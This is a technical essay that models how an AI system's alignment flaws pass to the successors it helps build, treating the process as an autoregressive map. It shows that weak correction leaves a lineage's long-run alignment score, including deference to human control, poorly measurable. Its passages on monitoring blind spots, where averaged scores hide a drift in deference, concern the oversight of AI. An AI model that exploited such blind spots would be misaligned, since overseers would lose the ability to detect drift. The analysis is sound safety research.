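# Why the fixed point of a weakly contracting succession map is poorly identified

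## The model: how one generation's alignment score leads to the next

When an AI system helps to build its successor, it may pass on some of its values, including any flaws in them. A succession map is a simple mathematical model of this inheritance that takes one generation's alignment score and gives the next generation's. The alignment score is a number for where a system falls on a single value dimension, such as how readily it accepts correction by its developers. A score of 0 represents the value the developers intended.

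Under the simplest map of this kind, data from past generations can show that a lineage is stable, meaning that disturbances fade from one system to the next, but leave the score at which it will settle almost undetermined. That score could be close to 0 or far from it, and the more slowly disturbances fade, the harder it is to estimate.

Developers already use their systems to build the next ones. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026.

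### The map and its fixed point

The map is

x(t+1) = c + a·x(t) + noise

where x(t) is the alignment score of generation t and x(t+1) that of its successor. Statisticians know it as a first-order autoregressive model.

The retention factor *a* is the share of a deviation that survives into the next generation. According to Business Standard's description of the same filing, Claude generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. A flaw in the parent could reach the successor through any of these routes, and the retention factor combines them all into one number.

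The constant c is the amount the building process adds to the score, whatever the parent's score was. For example, a training objective that slightly rewards flattery would push every generation's score in the same direction. In general, c is not the level towards which the lineage heads, though it is easy to misread it that way.

The noise covers all unsystematic differences from one succession to the next. It averages zero, and its standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) is σ, called the step noise.

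To find where the lineage settles, drop the noise and look for a score that the map leaves unchanged. Call it μ, put it on both sides, and solve:

μ = c + a·μ, so μ·(1−a) = c, so μ = c/(1−a).

The fixed point is also the sum of what remains of every past generation's push. Each generation adds c, of which a share a survives into the next generation and a share a² into the one after, so the total is c·(1 + a + a² + …) = c/(1−a). The long-run level is therefore the per-generation push multiplied by 1/(1−a), which is 10 when a = 0.9 and 100 when a = 0.99. When correction is weak, a push too small to notice in any one generation can move a lineage far from the intended value.

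Subtracting μ = c + a·μ from the map gives a more telling form:

x(t+1) − μ = a·(x(t) − μ) + noise.

The distance from the fixed point μ is multiplied by a each generation, so each generation closes a fraction 1−a of the remaining gap. This fraction is the correction rate.

If a = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the fixed point is 0.2/0.1 = 2. A noiseless lineage that starts at 10 has a next score of 0.2 + 0.9·10 = 9.2, followed by 8.48, 7.83 and 7.25. Its distance from 2 shrinks by a tenth each generation, from 8 to 7.2, 6.48, 5.83 and 5.25. The score is still 4.8 after ten generations and just under 3 after twenty.

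A map is contracting when it brings any two starting points closer together. This map is contracting when a is between 0 and 1. If a = 0.9, for example, two noiseless lineages that start 6 points apart are 5.4 points apart a generation later. (The map is also stable when a is between −1 and 0, where each successor overshoots to the far side of μ, but partial inheritance of a deviation suggests that a is positive.) The map is weakly contracting when a is below 1 but close to it.

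The half-life h expresses the speed of return as a number of generations. It solves aʰ = 1/2, so h = ln 2/(−ln a).

| Retention factor a | Correction rate 1−a | Half-life in generations | Stationary spread if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 13.5 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 69.0 | 7.09 |

At the bottom of the table, a small increase in the retention factor, from 0.95 to 0.99, makes the half-life about five times longer.

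### Stability, scatter and destination

Noise in the map keeps a lineage fluctuating around its fixed point μ. Each step multiplies the existing variance by a² and adds σ² of new variance. These effects eventually balance, leaving a constant variance s² that satisfies s² = a²·s² + σ². The standard deviation is therefore s = σ/√(1−a²), which is the stationary spread in the last column of the table.

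Whether a lineage is stable depends only on a, how widely it scatters depends on a and σ, and where it settles depends on a and c.

Suppose two lineages share a = 0.9 and σ = 1, but one has c = 0.2 and the other has c = 1. They are equally stable. Both scatter with a standard deviation of 2.29 and lose half of any disturbance in between six and seven generations. But the first settles around 2 and the second around 10. If the noise is normally distributed, the first spends about 95% of its time between −2.6 and 6.6, a range that includes the intended value. The second spends the same share of its time between 5.4 and 14.6, which does not include it. Cutting the step noise to a tenth would shrink the second lineage's standard deviation to 0.23, but the lineage would still be centered on the wrong level. Low scatter from one generation to the next suggests that σ is small but gives no information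 about c.

The starting score doesn't affect the fixed point either, since only a share aᵗ of the initial distance from it remains after t generations. Careful work on the first system in a lineage delays the drift away from the intended value, and under weak contraction the delay can be long. A noiseless lineage that starts exactly at the intended value, with a = 0.99 and c = 0.2, has its fixed point at 20 but has only reached 1.9 after ten generations. Anyone who watched those ten generations would see a well-aligned lineage with a slight upward drift.

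### The boundary at a = 1

At a = 1, each generation inherits all of its parent's deviation, so the correction rate is zero and the formula c/(1−a) divides by zero. The consequence depends on c.

If c = 0, the noiseless map is x(t+1) = x(t), and every level is a fixed point, so a lineage that starts at 50 stays at 50. With noise, the score follows a random walk. Each disturbance persists in full, and the score's standard deviation around its starting value grows as σ·√t. With σ = 1, that is 5 points after 25 generations and 10 after 100.

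If c is not 0, no fixed point exists, because μ = c + μ has no solution. The score drifts by an average of c each generation, without limit.

(Above 1 the equation has a solution again, but deviations from it grow, so a lineage disturbed even slightly moves away from it.)

A lineage with a = 0.99 is stable in principle, since it has a single fixed point and a finite spread. But over ten or twenty generations it behaves very much like a random walk or a steady drift, which makes μ hard to locate.

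### What it means to identify the fixed point

An observer sees only the scores and estimates a, c and μ from them. Each observed pair of a generation's score and its successor's is one transition.

Suppose a laboratory builds 100 successors from the same parent, which has a score of 10, and they score 0.8 points lower on average. A second batch of 100 would have a slightly different average because of noise. The standard error measures how much the average typically varies between batches. It equals σ/√n, which is 1/√100 = 0.1 here if σ = 1. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for the average change runs from −1.0 to −0.6. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

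That is a fairly precise measurement of one step. It is a poor guide to the destination. Here are five maps, all chosen to predict a fall of 0.7 from a score of 9:

| a | c | Expected change at 10 | Expected change at 8 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.90 | −0.50 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.80 | −0.60 | 2 |
| 0.95 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.65 | −5 |
| 0.99 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.69 | −61 |
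| 1 | −0.7 | −0.70 | −0.70 | none |

All five predicted changes at 10 lie inside the interval from −1.0 to −0.6, so the laboratory's 100 successors are compatible with a lineage that settles at 5.5, one that passes through the intended value and stops at −61, and one that never stops. To tell the map with a = 0.9 from the map with a = 0.95 using successors of this one parent, the standard error would need to be about 0.025, half the gap between their predictions. That takes 1,600 successors, while a real lineage has only one transition per generation.

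Statisticians call a quantity identified if different values of it would give the data different probabilities, so that unlimited data would eventually single out the true value. An identified quantity can still have a large standard error because the sample is small, whereas no sample is large enough to determine the value of a quantity that is not identified.

The expected next score is a·x(t) + (1−a)·μ, so the fixed point μ has weight 1−a. Changing μ by 10 points changes the expected next score by 5 points when a = 0.5, by 1 point when a = 0.9 and by 0.1 points when a = 0.99.

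When a = 1, the weight is zero and μ drops out of the equation. Any proposed destination gives the same probability to every possible record, and a million generations would not help. This is exact non-identification. (It is the case with c = 0. With c different from 0 the record does identify the drift, and there is no fixed point left to find.)

When a is slightly below 1, the fixed point μ is identified in the strict sense, because the average score converges to μ as the record grows without limit. But μ is poorly identified, because widely different values fit any record of realistic length almost equally well. More data would solve this in principle, but the variance of the estimate rises so steeply as a approaches 1 that, in practice, μ can be as hard to estimate as if it were not identified at all.

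### What the model takes for granted

The straight-line map is a simplification, and it would take experiments to tell whether chains of language models follow it even approximately. Real correction could be weak for small deviations that nobody notices and strong for large ones. The map would then be curved and could have several fixed points.

The model also uses a single alignment score, although values have many dimensions. A version with a score for each dimension would replace *a* with a table of numbers recording how each dimension influences the others. Contraction could then be strong in some directions and weak in others, so quick recovery on honesty would be little evidence of quick recovery on, for example, deference to human control.

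The assumption that a and c stay constant looks doubtful for current development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. These figures are uncertain. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the later filing does not define a "contribution" and that, by Anthropic's own account, no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The share of code also does not measure how much of a value deviation passes to the next generation. Still, the building process has changed so much in under two years that there is little reason to expect one retention factor throughout. A parent that does more of the work might transmit more of its deviation, or better automated audits might remove more of it.

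A related problem is deciding what counts as a generation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an assessment by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, which learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. A record built from public releases would omit such models. Omitting generations at regular intervals does limited harm, because the fixed point stays the same. For example, if an observer sees every second generation of a lineage with a = 0.9, the apparent retention factor is 0.81 and the apparent constant is c·(1+a), which give the same fixed point as the original values. Irregular omissions make a seem to vary even when it is constant.

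Independent noise means that one generation's disturbance doesn't help predict the next one's. Independence would fail if developers reused a flawed dataset for several generations, or if an audit tool kept missing the same flaws. Successive disturbances would then push the score in the same direction, and an observer who assumed independence would tend to overestimate a.

Lastly, a score of 3 has to mean the same thing for every system in the lineage. Developers revise their tests, and newer systems may reach the top of a scale that once separated older ones. Anthropic's figures for the success of Claude's coding sessions, which concern capability and not alignment, come from a Claude model acting as judge. If an alignment score relied on a judge that the developers replaced with each generation, the scoring standard would change along with the systems being scored. Even a fixed test has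 random scoring error, which, unlike step noise, the successor does not inherit. An error that inflates one generation's score is gone by the next, which looks like correction. An observer who ignores this will tend to underestimate a and conclude that the lineage is returning to its fixed point faster than it is.

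## Why the uncertainty grows as correction weakens

The fixed point μ has only a small weight, 1−a, in the expected next score, which limits how precisely it can be estimated from a record. This precision is easiest to calculate for a lineage that has already settled.

### What one transition contributes

Suppose for the moment that the observer knows a. Subtracting a·x(t) from the next score leaves (1−a)·μ plus noise, and dividing by 1−a turns a single transition into an estimate of μ:

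(x(t+1) − a·x(t))/(1−a) = μ + noise/(1−a).

Estimating μ requires dividing by 1 − a, which also magnifies the noise. In the lineage with a = 0.9 and a fixed point of 2, the expected score after a 10 is 9.2. If noise adds 0.5, the next score is 9.7 and the estimate of μ is (9.7 − 0.9 × 10)/(1 − 0.9) = 7, which is five points too high.

An estimate from one transition therefore has a standard deviation of σ/(1−a). The disturbances are independent, so averaging n such estimates divides this by √n:

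standard error of μ = σ/((1−a)√n).

For normally distributed noise, the information about μ is the reciprocal of the smallest variance an unbiased estimate of μ can have. One transition provides information (1−a)²/σ², and because the disturbances are independent, n transitions provide n(1−a)²/σ². Information is proportional to the square of the correction rate, 1−a, so if the rate is halved, an observer needs four times as many generations for the same precision.

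In practice the observer has to estimate a from the same record. In a settled lineage this costs almost nothing, provided the record is long. An error in μ shifts every predicted score in the same direction. An error in a shifts predictions one way when the lineage is above μ and the other way when it is below. A settled lineage spends about as much time on each side, so neither error can pass for the other. (A lineage that stays on one side of μ loses this protection, and its uncertainty is much larger.)

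LibreTexts' *Estimation of the Mean* derives the same standard error from the plain average of the scores, without using transitions. This derivation separates two causes of the uncertainty. Weak correction widens the scatter around μ, which multiplies the variance of a single score by 1/(1−a²). It also makes neighbouring scores more alike, so n scores give less information about μ than n independent ones would. This multiplies the variance of the average by (1+a)/(1−a). At a = 0.9, the factors are about 5.26 and 19, and their product is 1/(1−a)² = 100.

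### Checking the result with estimates of a and c

An analyst would usually fit a straight line to the transitions by least squares and calculate μ = c/(1−a) from the estimated slope a and intercept c. It isn't obvious that this gives the same precision, because both estimates contain errors and the formula divides c by 1−a, which is small.

The delta method handles such cases by treating the errors as small and adding up their effects. For c/(1−a) it gives

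error in μ ≈ (error in c + μ·error in a)/(1−a).

To turn this into a variance, the analyst needs the variances of both estimates and their covariance, which measures how far their errors move together. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Limit theory for an AR(1) model with intercept and a possible infinite variance*, derive the joint large-sample distribution of the two estimates. In the notation used here, their theorem gives:

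- variance of a: (1−a²)/n
- variance of c: σ²/n + μ²(1−a²)/n
- covariance of a and c: −μ(1−a²)/n

The variance of (error in c + μ·error in a) is the variance of c, plus 2μ times the covariance, plus μ² times the variance of a:

σ²/n + μ²(1−a²)/n − 2μ²(1−a²)/n + μ²(1−a²)/n = σ²/n.

All the terms in μ² cancel. Dividing by (1−a)² and taking the square root gives σ/((1−a)√n) again.

The cancellation is necessary because the standard error cannot depend on μ. Adding 100 to every score would change c and μ, but not how precisely the record locates the fixed point relative to the scores. The data determine the height of the fitted line best near the average score, so if the estimated slope is too high, the intercept tends to be too low, and the two errors largely offset each other at the fixed point.

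Ignoring the covariance between the estimates of a and c greatly overstates the uncertainty in μ. With a = 0.9, c = 1, σ = 1 and n = 20, the standard error of c is 1.0, as large as c itself. Treating the two estimates as independent gives an uncertainty of 14 points for μ, whereas the correct large-sample figure is 2.24.

### The retention factor becomes easier to estimate

Weak correction has the opposite effect on the estimate of a. The precision of a slope depends on how widely the points spread along the horizontal axis. In a settled lineage that spread is s = σ/√(1−a²), so the standard error of a is σ/(s√n), or

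√((1−a²)/n).

The step noise cancels, and the expression shrinks as a approaches 1. Wider scatter gives the slope more leverage. Here are both standard errors for 20 transitions with σ = 1:

| a | Standard error of μ | Standard error of a | Standard error of a divided by 1−a | Transitions needed to locate μ to within a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 16 |
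| 0.9 | 2.24 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 4.47 | 0.07 | 1.40 | 1,600 |
| 0.99 | 22.4 | 0.03 | 3.15 | 40,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the standard error of a falls by a factor of about six, while that of μ rises by a factor of fifty. Someone who judged the record only by the standard error of a would think its quality was improving.

The fourth column shows why a small error in a is still a problem. The fixed point depends on 1−a, which shrinks faster than the error does. An error of 0.03 is small relative to a retention factor of 0.99, but it is three times the correction rate of 0.01.

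For the same reason, the last row lies outside the range where the formula holds. The delta method assumes that the error in a is small compared with 1−a. At a = 0.99 with 20 transitions, an estimate one standard error too high would be 1.02, which describes a lineage with no stable fixed point. An estimate one standard error too low would be 0.96, which implies correction four times as fast as the true rate. The standard error of 22.4 would be accurate if a were known, but here it shows only that the record is far too short. The assumption is already doubtful in the rows for 0.9 and 0.95. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the usual normal approximation for a is also poor in small samples when a is close to 1.

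Evidence that a lineage is stable does help to locate its fixed point. That evidence is an estimate of a that lies several standard errors below 1. In large samples, that number of standard errors multiplied by the standard error of μ equals s, the stationary spread. If the estimate is three standard errors below 1, the standard error of μ is therefore a third of s. But s grows as correction weakens, and a third of a wide spread can still include both acceptable and unacceptable values. At a = 0.99, a third of s is 2.4 points, and it takes about 1,800 transitions to reach that precision.

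### How long a record has to be

Whether a sample is large enough for the large-sample formula depends on the number of generations, n, relative to 1/(1−a). Most of a disturbance to a lineage dies out over a few multiples of 1/(1−a) generations. The ratio is n(1−a), which equals 10, 2, 1 and 0.2 for the four rows of the table.

Giraitis and Phillips (2012), in *Mean and Autocovariance Function Estimation Near the Boundary of Stationarity*, studied this problem for a broad class of models, letting a move closer to 1 as the record grows. This assumption gives approximations for a record of fixed length whose a is close to 1, and isn't meant to describe real lineages. Ordinary large-sample theory handles such a record badly because any fixed a below 1 looks far from 1 if the record is long enough.

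Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, report the rates. Let the correction rate shrink in proportion to n^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1, so that a larger α means a faster approach to 1. Two things then happen at different points:

- The average score has an approximately normal distribution, once divided by its standard error, for every α in this range. The underlying condition is close to requiring that n(1−a) grow without limit.
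- The average converges to μ only when α is below 1/2. Its error then shrinks at the rate 1/√(n^(1−2α)).

The second result also follows from the formula for the standard error. Replacing 1−a with n^(−α) gives σ·n^(α−1/2), which falls with n only if α is below 1/2. When α = 1/2, so that 1−a = 1/√n, the standard error stays at σ however large n is. For example, 100 transitions with a = 0.9 and 10,000 transitions with a = 0.99 both give a standard error of σ for μ.

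When α is between 1/2 and 1, a longer record makes the normal approximation more accurate but the estimate less precise. An observer with more data can therefore state the uncertainty more reliably, even though it is larger. With α = 3/4, for example, a record of 100 transitions has a correction rate of 0.032 and a standard error of 3.2σ. At 10,000 transitions, the correction rate is 0.001 and the standard error is 10σ.

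At α = 1 the correction rate 1−a is proportional to 1/n, so n(1−a) stays fixed as the record grows. Coroneo and Iacone point out that the average then does not converge to μ. Its error grows like √n.

Their simulations show that persistence can make a real difference much harder to detect. They tested whether two forecasts were equally accurate on average, using 50 observations and a true average difference of −1. One version of the test detected the difference in 88.5% of runs when the underlying series had no persistence, in 58% when persistence was 0.5 and in 21% when it was 0.8. At 0.8, the same test also reported a difference in 18% of the runs where there was none.

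The first score matters in short records too. If a lineage had already settled before the record began, any single score varies around μ with standard deviation s. For a = 0.99, s is 7.09 points, far less than the 22.4 in the table, and the exact standard deviation of the average of 20 settled scores is about 6.9. The formula based on transitions does not use this information. But 20 generations at a = 0.99 are less than a third of a half-life, so an observer could not tell from the record whether the lineage had settled.

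### Noise that is not constant

The formula assumes that every step has the same moderate noise. Liu and Liu also consider noise that includes rare, very large disturbances, with tails just heavy enough to make the variance infinite. The estimate of a then converges as fast as before, but the estimate of c converges more slowly. A lineage with occasional severe accidents in training might therefore still give a good estimate of the retention factor but a worse estimate of the destination.

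Noise can also grow with the score. This is plausible if the score counts failures on a fixed set of test prompts, because the count can vary more when a system fails often. In *Near-Unit-Root Theory for Affine Processes*, Anne, Lu and colleagues (2026) study models in which scores cannot be negative and the variance of the next score rises in proportion to the present one. When 1−a is of order 1/n, the least-squares estimate of c does not converge as the record grows, whereas in the ordinary model with constant noise it converges at the rate 1/√n.

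If correction is somewhat stronger, so that n(1−a) grows, the estimate of c converges again. Anne and colleagues explain this by dividing the record into blocks of about 1/(1−a) generations. Each block behaves like a nearly unstable series and gives a poor estimate on its own, but the errors average out as the number of blocks, n(1−a), increases.

In such a model, the earlier formula for the standard error of the fixed point still works for long records if σ² is the average variance of a step. For example, a failure count that follows a Poisson distribution with a = 0.95 and c = 1 settles around 20. The variance of a Poisson count equals its expected value, so the typical step noise is √20, or about 4.5. After 100 transitions, the standard error of μ is 8.9 failures, compared with 2 if σ were a constant 1.

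### Where a shallow line crosses zero

The algebra has a simple picture. Subtract x(t) from both sides of the map to get the change in one step:

x(t+1) − x(t) = (1−a)·(μ − x(t)) + noise.

In a plot of the one-step change against the present score, the transitions scatter around a straight line with slope −(1−a). The average change is positive below μ and negative above it, so the line crosses zero at μ. Estimating the fixed point means finding this crossing.

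Fisheries scientists use this plot, known as the Gulland and Holt plot, to estimate the length at which a fish stops growing. They measure and mark fish, measure them again at recapture, and plot growth rate against average length. The guide to the method from the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, describes a growth rate that falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the final length. The user finds that length by dividing the intercept by the slope and reversing the sign. The procedure accepts as few as three pairs of measurements, but if the line is shallow, three pairs could put the zero crossing almost anywhere.

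With twenty transitions and σ = 1, the height of the line in the middle of the data has a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22. Raising or lowering the line by that much moves the crossing sideways by 0.45 if the slope is −0.5, but by 4.5 if the slope is −0.05. These sideways shifts are the standard errors in the table, calculated by dividing the vertical error by the absolute value of the slope.

So far the crossing has been in the middle of the data. If it is a distance D away, an error in the slope matters as well, because the line pivots around the middle of the data and the pivoting has more effect further out. The variance of the crossing becomes approximately

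(σ²/n + D²·variance of a)/(1−a)².

In a settled lineage, D is close to zero and the second term disappears. The five maps in the earlier table of expected changes are lines with different slopes that pass through one point. When all the data lie near that point, the choice of fixed point depends entirely on the slope.

### A lineage still travelling towards its fixed point

A lineage that started far from μ and corrects slowly may stay on one side of μ for its whole recorded history. The observer then has to extrapolate the line beyond the data to find where it reaches zero, and the second term dominates the variance.

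Let L be the distance to the fixed point. If n(1−a) is small, the lineage covers only a small part of L, so its speed stays near (1−a)·L per generation, and if this drift is much larger than the noise, the scores lie almost evenly along a stretch of length n(1−a)·L. Points spread evenly along a stretch have a variance of one-twelfth of its length squared. The variance of a slope is σ² divided by n times that quantity:

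variance of a ≈ 12σ²/(n³(1−a)²L²).

Putting this into the formula for the crossing, with D equal to L, gives

variance of μ ≈ 12σ²/((1−a)⁴n³).

The same factor of 12 appears in Liu and Liu's results for a lineage with a = 1 and a steady drift c, where the variance of the estimated slope is 12σ²/(c²n³). Here c takes the place of the speed (1−a)·L.

The uncertainty in the fixed point does not depend on L, the lineage's starting distance from it. Doubling L makes the lineage move twice as fast, which halves the error in the slope, but the observer also has to extend the line twice as far.

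The variance is now inversely proportional to the fourth power of the correction rate, so halving the rate makes the standard error four times as large, compared with twice as large for a settled lineage. But extra generations help more. Doubling the number of generations recorded divides the standard error by 2.8 while the approximation holds, compared with 1.4 after the lineage has settled.

Suppose a = 0.95 and the lineage starts 100σ above its fixed point, μ. After ten generations it has moved 40σ and is still 60σ away. The approximate formula gives a standard error of 43.8σ for μ, and the full regression calculation, using the noiseless path, gives about 43σ. The formula for a settled lineage gives 6.3σ, so using it here would make the interval for μ about seven times too narrow.

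The estimate of a is more precise than in a settled lineage. Its standard error is 0.027, whereas ten transitions of a settled lineage would give 0.099. But 0.027 is more than half of the correction rate of 0.05. If the estimated correction rate is one standard error too low, the estimated fixed point is 93σ beyond the true one, whereas an error of the same size in the other direction puts it only 28σ short. The uncertainty therefore extends further in the direction the lineage is moving.

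A lineage that starts 300σ from its fixed point covers 120σ in ten generations. The standard error of a is then 0.009, which places a more than five standard errors below 1 and is strong evidence that the lineage is stable. Yet the standard error of the fixed point is still about 43σ, nearly 14 times the scatter the lineage will have once it settles. So while a lineage is still moving toward its fixed point, strong evidence of stability does not locate that point to within a fraction of the scatter, as it does in a settled lineage.

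Observing more generations does reduce the uncertainty. After 40 generations, the standard error of μ falls to about 6.4σ, but the lineage that started 100σ away has already covered 87σ of that distance. For an alignment score, an estimate that arrives this late may not be useful.

When the correction rate is g/n for some fixed number g, the standard error of μ is √12·σ·√n/g². This error grows with the length of the record, even though the estimates of a and c both become more precise.

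### Curved maps

Correction need not be proportional to the deviation. Suppose the expected next score is f(x), where f is a smooth curve, and μ is a level with f(μ) = μ. Suppose also that an observer estimates the whole curve slightly too high, by a constant b. The estimated fixed point then moves until the extra correction balances the error:

shift in μ ≈ b/(1−f′(μ)),

where f′(μ) is the slope of the map at the fixed point. An error of 0.1 in the map moves the fixed point by 0.2 if the slope there is 0.5 and by 2 if it is 0.95. For the straight-line map f′(μ) is a, and this is the zero-crossing argument again.

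The formula depends only on the slope near the fixed point. Strong correction of large deviations does not help locate μ if small deviations hardly shrink. For example, if each generation reduces a deviation d by 0.001·d³, a deviation of 10 shrinks by 1 point in one generation, but a deviation of 1 shrinks by only 0.001. The slope at the fixed point is then exactly 1, so the formula divides by zero. The true shift is finite because correction strengthens with distance from the fixed point, but it is still large. An error of 0.1 in the map moves the fixed point by 4.6 points, and an error of 0.01 still moves it by 2.2.

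If the true map has a slope between 0 and some q below 1 everywhere, and the estimated map is never wrong by more than b, then the estimated fixed point is at most b/(1−q) from the true one. This is because the gap between the two fixed points is at most b plus q times that gap. With q = 0.5 the bound is 2b, and with q = 0.99 it is 100b. To use the bound, though, an observer needs to know the slope in regions the lineage may never have visited.

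When a curve has several fixed points, a small error may remove one rather than just shift it. For example, a plot of one-step change against score might dip just below zero, to −0.05, then rise above it again and finally cross downwards at a much higher score. A lineage approaching from the left would settle at the first crossing. If the curve were 0.06 higher, that crossing would disappear and the lineage would continue to the final one. An observer who cannot measure changes to within 0.06 cannot tell at which of the two crossings the lineage will settle.

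### Several value dimensions

With several alignment scores, x, c and μ become lists of numbers, and the table of influences that replaces a is a matrix, A. The fixed point solves μ = c + A·μ, so

μ = (I−A)⁻¹·c,

where I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged. The inverse (I−A)⁻¹ does the work that 1/(1−a) did before.

The simplest case is a symmetric A with equal, independent noise in every dimension. The scores can then be recombined into directions that evolve separately, each following a one-dimensional map with its own correction rate. If two directions have correction rates of 0.5 and 0.02, then after 400 transitions with σ = 1, the standard error of the fixed point is 0.1 in the first direction and 2.5 in the second. The second error is 25 times larger because its correction rate is 25 times smaller. The plausible fixed points form a long, thin ellipse, and the fixed point's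 position is seriously uncertain only along the weakly corrected direction.

These directions need not match the dimensions that developers measure. Suppose they score honesty and deference to human control, and training quickly corrects any change that moves both scores together but hardly corrects a trade of one for the other. With the same two correction rates, the matrix is

| | From honesty | From deference |
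|---|---|---|
| To honesty | 0.74 | −0.24 |
| To deference | −0.24 | 0.74 |

Treating 0.74 as an ordinary retention factor would give a standard error of about 0.19 for each score's fixed point. The actual standard error is 1.77, because each score has a component along the slow direction. The fixed point of the two scores' average is well determined, with a standard error of 0.07, so a summary measure that averages them would look reassuring even though the balance between honesty and deference was almost unknown.

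A weakly corrected dimension can also make a strongly corrected one uncertain by feeding into it. If the honesty score closes half of its own gap each generation but also increases by 0.3 times the deference score, its fixed point depends on where deference settles. If deference has a correction rate of 0.02, the standard error of its fixed point is 2.5 after 400 transitions. The standard error for honesty is then about 1.5, compared with 0.1 if deference had no effect on it.

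## What short histories can show: a stable lineage with an unknown destination

In a single settled lineage, as the previous section showed, evidence of stability also helps to locate the fixed point. One number measures both. Call it K:

K = √(n(1−a)/(1+a)).

K is the number of standard errors between a and 1. It also equals the stationary spread s divided by the standard error of the fixed point.

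It is therefore wrong to call a settled lineage clearly stable but its destination unknown, if "unknown" means uncertain compared with the lineage's own scatter. But the description can be right if someone needs to know μ to within a fixed number of points. The following records all have K = 3 and σ = 1:

| a | Transitions needed for K = 3 | Stationary spread | 95% interval for μ |
|---|---|---|---|
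| 0.5 | 27 | 1.15 | ±0.8 |
| 0.9 | 171 | 2.29 | ±1.5 |
| 0.99 | 1,791 | 7.09 | ±4.7 |
| 0.999 | 17,991 | 22.4 | ±15 |

The evidence for stability is equally strong in every row. If the developers require the lineage to settle within one point of the intended value, the record in the top row could show that it will, but the record in the bottom row could not, even though it is more than 600 times as long.

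For an alignment score, the fixed tolerance is usually the one that matters. Whether a level of deception is acceptable depends on the harm it does, and wide scatter in a lineage doesn't make a worse average more acceptable.

### Stable at ten standard errors

In a settled lineage, all the variation in the parents' scores comes from the lineage's own scatter, so K links stability to destination. A laboratory can break this link by choosing the parents.

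Suppose a = 0.95, σ = 1 and μ = 3. The laboratory builds 50 successors from parents that score 23 and another 50 from parents that score −17, which are 20σ above and below the fixed point. On average, the successors of the high-scoring parents score 1 point lower than their parents, and those of the low-scoring parents score 1 point higher. Each average has a standard error of 1/√50, or about 0.14.

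The evidence for stability is the difference between the two averages, which is 2 points with a standard error of 0.2. The laboratory can therefore rule out a = 1 at ten standard errors.

The midpoint of the two averages provides the evidence about the destination, because it estimates the expected change at a score of 3. This estimate is zero, with a standard error of 0.1. With a correction rate of 0.05, an error of that size moves the estimated fixed point by 2 points, so the 95% interval for μ is about ±4, from −1 to 7. The interval includes the intended value and also levels more than two stationary spreads away from it.

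Choosing more extreme parents strengthens the evidence for stability but does not narrow the interval for μ. With parents 200σ either side of μ, the averages would differ by 20 points, a hundred times the standard error, which would still be 0.2. The midpoint would still have a standard error of 0.1, and the interval for μ would still be ±4. To halve that interval, the laboratory would need four times as many successors.

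The fixed point in this example lies exactly between the two groups of parents, so locating it involves no extrapolation, unlike with the travelling lineage in the previous section. The uncertainty comes entirely from the shallow slope.

The example assumes that the map is straight over a range of 40 points. If small deviations shrink more slowly than large ones, the laboratory will overestimate its precision. By comparison, in a record of 100 transitions from one settled lineage with a = 0.95, K is only 1.6, too low to establish stability.

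### Fieller's confidence set

The intervals so far rely on the delta method, which always gives a finite interval, even when the data barely show that a is below 1. The statistician E. C. Fieller developed a better method for ratios in papers between 1932 and 1954. It applies here because the fixed point is the ratio of c to 1−a.

Fieller's method tests each possible level m. If m is the fixed point, the expected change at m is zero. The estimated change at m is ĉ − (1−â)m, where ĉ and â are the estimates of c and a. The analyst divides this by its standard error, which takes account of the covariance between ĉ and â, and keeps m if the result is between −q and q. The critical value q is about 2 for 95% confidence. The confidence set consists of all the levels the analyst keeps, which are those at which the data are compatible with no expected change.

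In the plot of one-step change against present score, this means drawing a band q standard errors above and below the fitted line. The set is the part of the horizontal axis inside the band. The band is narrowest at the average score and widens on both sides.

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) explains that the confidence set can take three shapes. The shape depends on two test ratios: the estimated correction rate and the average change over the record, each divided by its standard error.

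If the correction-rate ratio exceeds q, the set is an ordinary bounded interval, though in general it is not symmetric around the estimate.

If the correction-rate ratio is below q but the squares of the two ratios add up to more than q², the set contains everything except a gap. This happens when the lineage is clearly moving but the data do not show that it is slowing down. The gap covers the recent scores, where the expected change is clearly not zero. If the score is rising, levels far above the gap remain in the set because correction could be weak enough for the rise to continue a long way. The set also includes levels far below the gap, because a could be above 1, in which case the lineage is moving away from an unstable fixed point at a lower score. Assuming that a is below 1 rules out the lower levels but still leaves no upper limit on the destination.

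If the squares add up to less than q², the set is the whole line, so the data don't rule out any destination. In this case, the lineage is neither clearly moving nor clearly correcting.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends the delta method only when the denominator is many standard errors from zero, where his simulations show that it approximates Fieller's limits very well. In a settled lineage whose average change is near zero, the relation between the two is simple. Fieller's set extends

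q·(standard error of μ)/√(1 − q²/K²)

either side of the estimate, using the estimated values. The numerator is the delta-method margin. For the 100 chosen parents the correction-rate ratio of 10 takes the place of K, and the square root is 0.98. Fieller's interval is ±4.05, compared with ±3.97 from the delta method.

A shorter record gives a larger difference. With 60 transitions, σ = 1 and an estimated a of 0.8, the standard error of μ is 1/(0.2·√60) = 0.65, so the delta method gives an interval of about ±1.3. K is 2.58, which makes the square root 0.63 and Fieller's interval about ±2.0. If K fell to q, the square root would be zero and the interval would be unbounded.

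### The critical value near a = 1

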